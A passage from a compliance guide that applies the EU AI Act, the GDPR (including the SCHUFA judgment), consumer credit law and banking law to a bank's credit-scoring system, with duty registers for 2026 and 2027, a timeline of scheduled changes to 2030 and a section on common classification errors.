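The ban on social scoring is the Article 5 prohibition that comes closest to covering the bank's system. Judging applicants by their income and debts does not breach it, but judging them by their friends or hobbies could, because they might be treated unfavourably in a context unrelated to that data. The bank should be able to explain why each piece of data is relevant to repayment.

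The software is not a product under Annex I, but it matches point 5(b) of Annex III, which covers evaluating people's creditworthiness. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists this as one of four uses under point 5. The law firm William Fry notes that the Commission's draft guidelines treat such a system as high-risk whatever else it does, so adding a fraud check would not change the result. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply because the system profiles applicants.

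The bank should classify the system as high-risk from 2 December 2027, because point 5(b) covers creditworthiness in general and does not distinguish between kinds of credit. The bank might still argue that a loan for a holiday is not essential. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), the same draft treats bank accounts and mortgages as essential services, but not stock trading or premium credit cards.

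### The register on 6 December 2026

At this date most of the bank's duties come from outside the AI Act. "Legislators" in the tables means Parliament and the Council.

| Duty | Source | Who can change it | Applies since | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices | AI Act Art. 5 | Legislators | 2 February 2025; newest bans 2 December 2026 | Reasons for using each type of data |
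| Support staff's AI literacy | AI Act Art. 4 | Legislators | 2 February 2025; current wording 27 July 2026 | Training plan and records |
| Protect any sensitive data used to test for bias | AI Act Art. 4a; GDPR Art. 9 | Legislators | 27 July 2026 (Art. 4a) | Reasons why other data will not do; access and deletion records |
| Have a legal basis; inform applicants | GDPR Arts. 6 and 13 to 15 | Legislators | 25 May 2018 | Privacy notice; sample explanations |
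| Offer safeguards for automated decisions | GDPR Art. 22, as interpreted in SCHUFA | Legislators; the Court of Justice can revise its interpretation | 25 May 2018; judgment of 7 December 2023 | Log of reviews and changed decisions |
| Assess the impact on data protection | GDPR Art. 35 | Legislators | 25 May 2018 | Signed assessment |
| Assess creditworthiness from relevant, accurate data; explain and review on request | National law implementing Directive (EU) 2023/2225, Art. 18 | Legislators for the directive; national parliament for the law | 20 November 2026 | List of data sources; written procedure; case files |
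| Do not discriminate | National equality law | National parliament, within EU directives | Varies by country | Approval and error rates by group |
| Govern credit risk and models | National law implementing Directive 2013/36/EU | Legislators; national parliament | Varies by country | Validation report; management approval |
| Review model ratings with human judgement, if the bank uses them to calculate capital | Capital Requirements Regulation, Art. 174 | Legislators | 1 January 2014 | Log of overridden ratings |
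| Manage IT risk | Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 | Legislators; the Commission for technical standards | 17 January 2025 | Risk framework; incident log |

Article 4a allows the bank to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias if other data would not work and it follows strict safeguards. It does not require the bank to test. Before the Omnibus, this permission was in Article 10, which does not apply yet. The move lets the bank start testing well before the redesigned version has to comply.

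### How the SCHUFA judgment affects the bank

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, and it refused to reveal the factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision.

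The Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's decision on the loan counted, the agency could escape Article 22, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

That gap does not arise here because the bank calculates its own scores. The bank could argue that its loan officers make the decisions, but this argument is risky if they nearly always follow the score. Rare disagreement does not prove that the review is a formality, since officers would also rarely disagree with a very accurate score. The bank needs evidence that its officers have the information, time and authority to disagree, and that they sometimes do.

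If Article 22 applies, the bank needs one of three grounds: necessity for the contract, authorisation by law or the applicant's explicit consent. Where it relies on the contract or on consent, applicants can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The bank must also explain automated decisions. In C-203/22, a 2025 case about a mobile phone contract, the Court held that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might instead explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

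### What credit and banking law add

The new consumer credit directive makes the argument over Article 22 less important for the bank. Whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for an explanation and a human review, even if a loan officer made the original decision. The directive applies to the bank through national law, so the register should cite the national provision. If the member state has not implemented the directive, the bank should note this and check again.

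The directive also bars the bank from using sensitive data or data from social networks in the assessment. This could be a problem for the redesigned version, because account transactions may reveal payments to a clinic, a church or a trade union. The bank has to filter out such payments before scoring. It may still use sensitive data under Article 4a to test the model for bias, but must keep that work separate from decisions on applicants.

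Banking law mainly protects the bank's solvency, while credit law and the AI Act protect the applicant. A model can predict losses accurately across all borrowers and still treat one group unfairly, so a banking supervisor's approval does not establish that the model is unbiased. DLA Piper (2026) describes fitting the AI Act onto the existing rules for bank models as a key challenge for the sector.

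### The register on 2 December 2027

The bank first checks every row from 2026 against the current law. Some may have changed, including the one on Article 22 of the GDPR, which the Commission proposed to reword in November 2025. It then adds the AI Act's high-risk duties, because the redesign is probably a significant change. On the law as it stands in December 2026, these are the new rows:

| Duty | Source (AI Act) | Who can change it | Date | Evidence |
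|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | Art. 9 | Legislators | From 2 December 2027 | Risk file that covers fundamental rights |
| Use suitable data and check for bias | Art. 10 | Legislators | From 2 December 2027 | Dataset descriptions; test results |
| Document the system | Art. 11 and Annex IV | Legislators; the Commission for Annex IV | Before launch | Technical file within the bank's financial records |
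| Keep logs | Arts. 12, 19 and 26(6) | Legislators | From launch | Logs kept for at least six months |
| Write instructions and provide human oversight | Arts. 13, 14 and 26 | Legislators | Before launch | Instructions; names and training of overseers |
| Ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Art. 15 | Legislators | From 2 December 2027 | Test report with thresholds |
| Manage quality | Art. 17 | Legislators | From 2 December 2027 | Banking governance records, plus the parts those rules do not replace |
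| Assess conformity, sign the declaration and affix the CE marking | Arts. 43, 47 and 48; Annexes V and VI | Legislators; the Commission for the annexes, and to require an outside assessment | Before launch | Assessment; signed declaration |
| Register the system | Art. 49 and Annex VIII | Legislators | Before launch | Database entry |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights | Art. 27 | Legislators; the AI Office for the template | Before first use | Completed template; notice to the authority |
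| Inform applicants and explain decisions | Arts. 26(11) and 86 | Legislators | From launch | Notice; sample explanations |
| Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Arts. 26(5), 72 and 73 | Legislators | From launch | Monitoring plan; reports |

All these rows depend on point 5(b) of Annex III, which the Commission can amend by delegated act. The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, so the bank will mostly use the explanations it prepares under the GDPR and credit law.

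If the bank kept the March 2026 version unchanged, none of these rows would apply. Read literally, Article 111(2) exempts older systems from the whole Act except Article 5, so the bank would even be free of the literacy duty it already had. The legislators probably did not intend this, because recital 39 refers to "additional" obligations.

The bank could also launch the redesign on 1 December 2027 and stay exempt. The benefit would be limited, because all the duties would apply after the next significant change, and credit and data protection law already require some of the same work. A rushed launch also increases the risk of errors that those laws penalise.

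Fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches by providers and deployers, and €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices, according to Eduverse.

The bank lists non-binding material separately. For 2026 this includes EN 18286 on quality management, the draft classification guidelines of 19 May 2026 and the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents of 26 September 2025. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on granting loans also belong here, although banks must make every effort to follow them. By December 2027 the bank should replace each draft with its final version, if there is one.

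### Scheduled changes to 2030

Most of the AI Act dates below appear in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* gives the 2029 dates. "Platform" means the Commission's AI Act Single Information Platform.

| Date | Scheduled change | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Final guidelines on high-risk classification | Platform |
| After 15 January 2027 | Final template for fundamental rights assessments | Platform |
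| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive | Official Journal (already published) |
| 1 August 2027 | Guidelines on combining AI Act and product-law procedures | Platform |
| 2 August 2027 | Delegated acts limiting duplicate duties for Section A products | Commission's register of delegated acts on adoption; Official Journal after the objection period |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state has a regulatory sandbox | National authorities' websites |
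| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models from before August 2025 must comply | AI Act Art. 111(3) |
| 2 September 2027 | Guidance and template for monitoring after sale | Platform |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems | AI Act Art. 113 |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation | NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies, once designated |
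| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I systems | AI Act Art. 113 |
| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements for machinery | Official Journal, as delegated acts |
| 2 August 2028 | Review of Annex III's area headings | Commission report on EUR-Lex |
| 1 August 2029 | First term of the original delegated powers ends | Official Journal |
| 2 August 2029 | Evaluation of the whole Act | Commission report on EUR-Lex |
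| 1 August 2030 | The new toy regulation replaces the 2009 directive | Official Journal (already published) |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems for public authorities must comply | AI Act Art. 111(2) |
| 31 December 2030 | Older components of EU databases must comply | AI Act Art. 111(1) |

The calendar leaves out changes without a fixed date, such as the medical device reform, new standards and any amendment to Annex III after a yearly review. The company has to check the Official Journal regularly for them.

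### Common errors and how to spot them

A register wrongly **uses the 2024 text** if it gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older high-risk systems, omits points (ba) and (bb) of Article 5, or cites Article 10(5) for bias testing. In August 2026, even the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gave the new start dates for high-risk systems but the old cut-off. They also gave 31 December 2030 as the deadline for public authorities, almost five months later than the law allows. The *Article 111* and Article 97 pages on artificialintelligenceact.eu mix the new and old wording.

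A classification such as "point 5, essential services", with no letter after it, is a sign that someone read only Annex III's headings. An insurer that does this may wrongly treat its car insurance pricing as high-risk, while a bank may wrongly treat its consumer lending as not high-risk because it doesn't consider such loans essential.

A carmaker that treats Section B as an exemption might write "AI Act: not applicable" in its register and include no rows from vehicle approval law. The register needs a row for that law even while the law contains no AI requirements for the brakes. It also needs separate rows for AI that is not a safety component, such as a voice assistant.

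**Treating guidelines as law** shows up in the source column as a Commission document cited without an article. If a bank left its premium credit cards out of the high-risk class only because of the draft guidelines, it would have no legal basis for doing so if a court read point 5(b) more broadly. Secure Privacy points out, though, that a company that departs from the guidelines needs written reasons.

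**A sectoral reclassification may have been missed** if the system's classification is older than the latest version of the sectoral act. For instance, after the device reform has changed Rule 11, a maker of medical software might still rely on a class it determined in 2026. For machinery, the signs are entries that still place the product in Section A, or that cite the 2006 directive after 20 January 2027.
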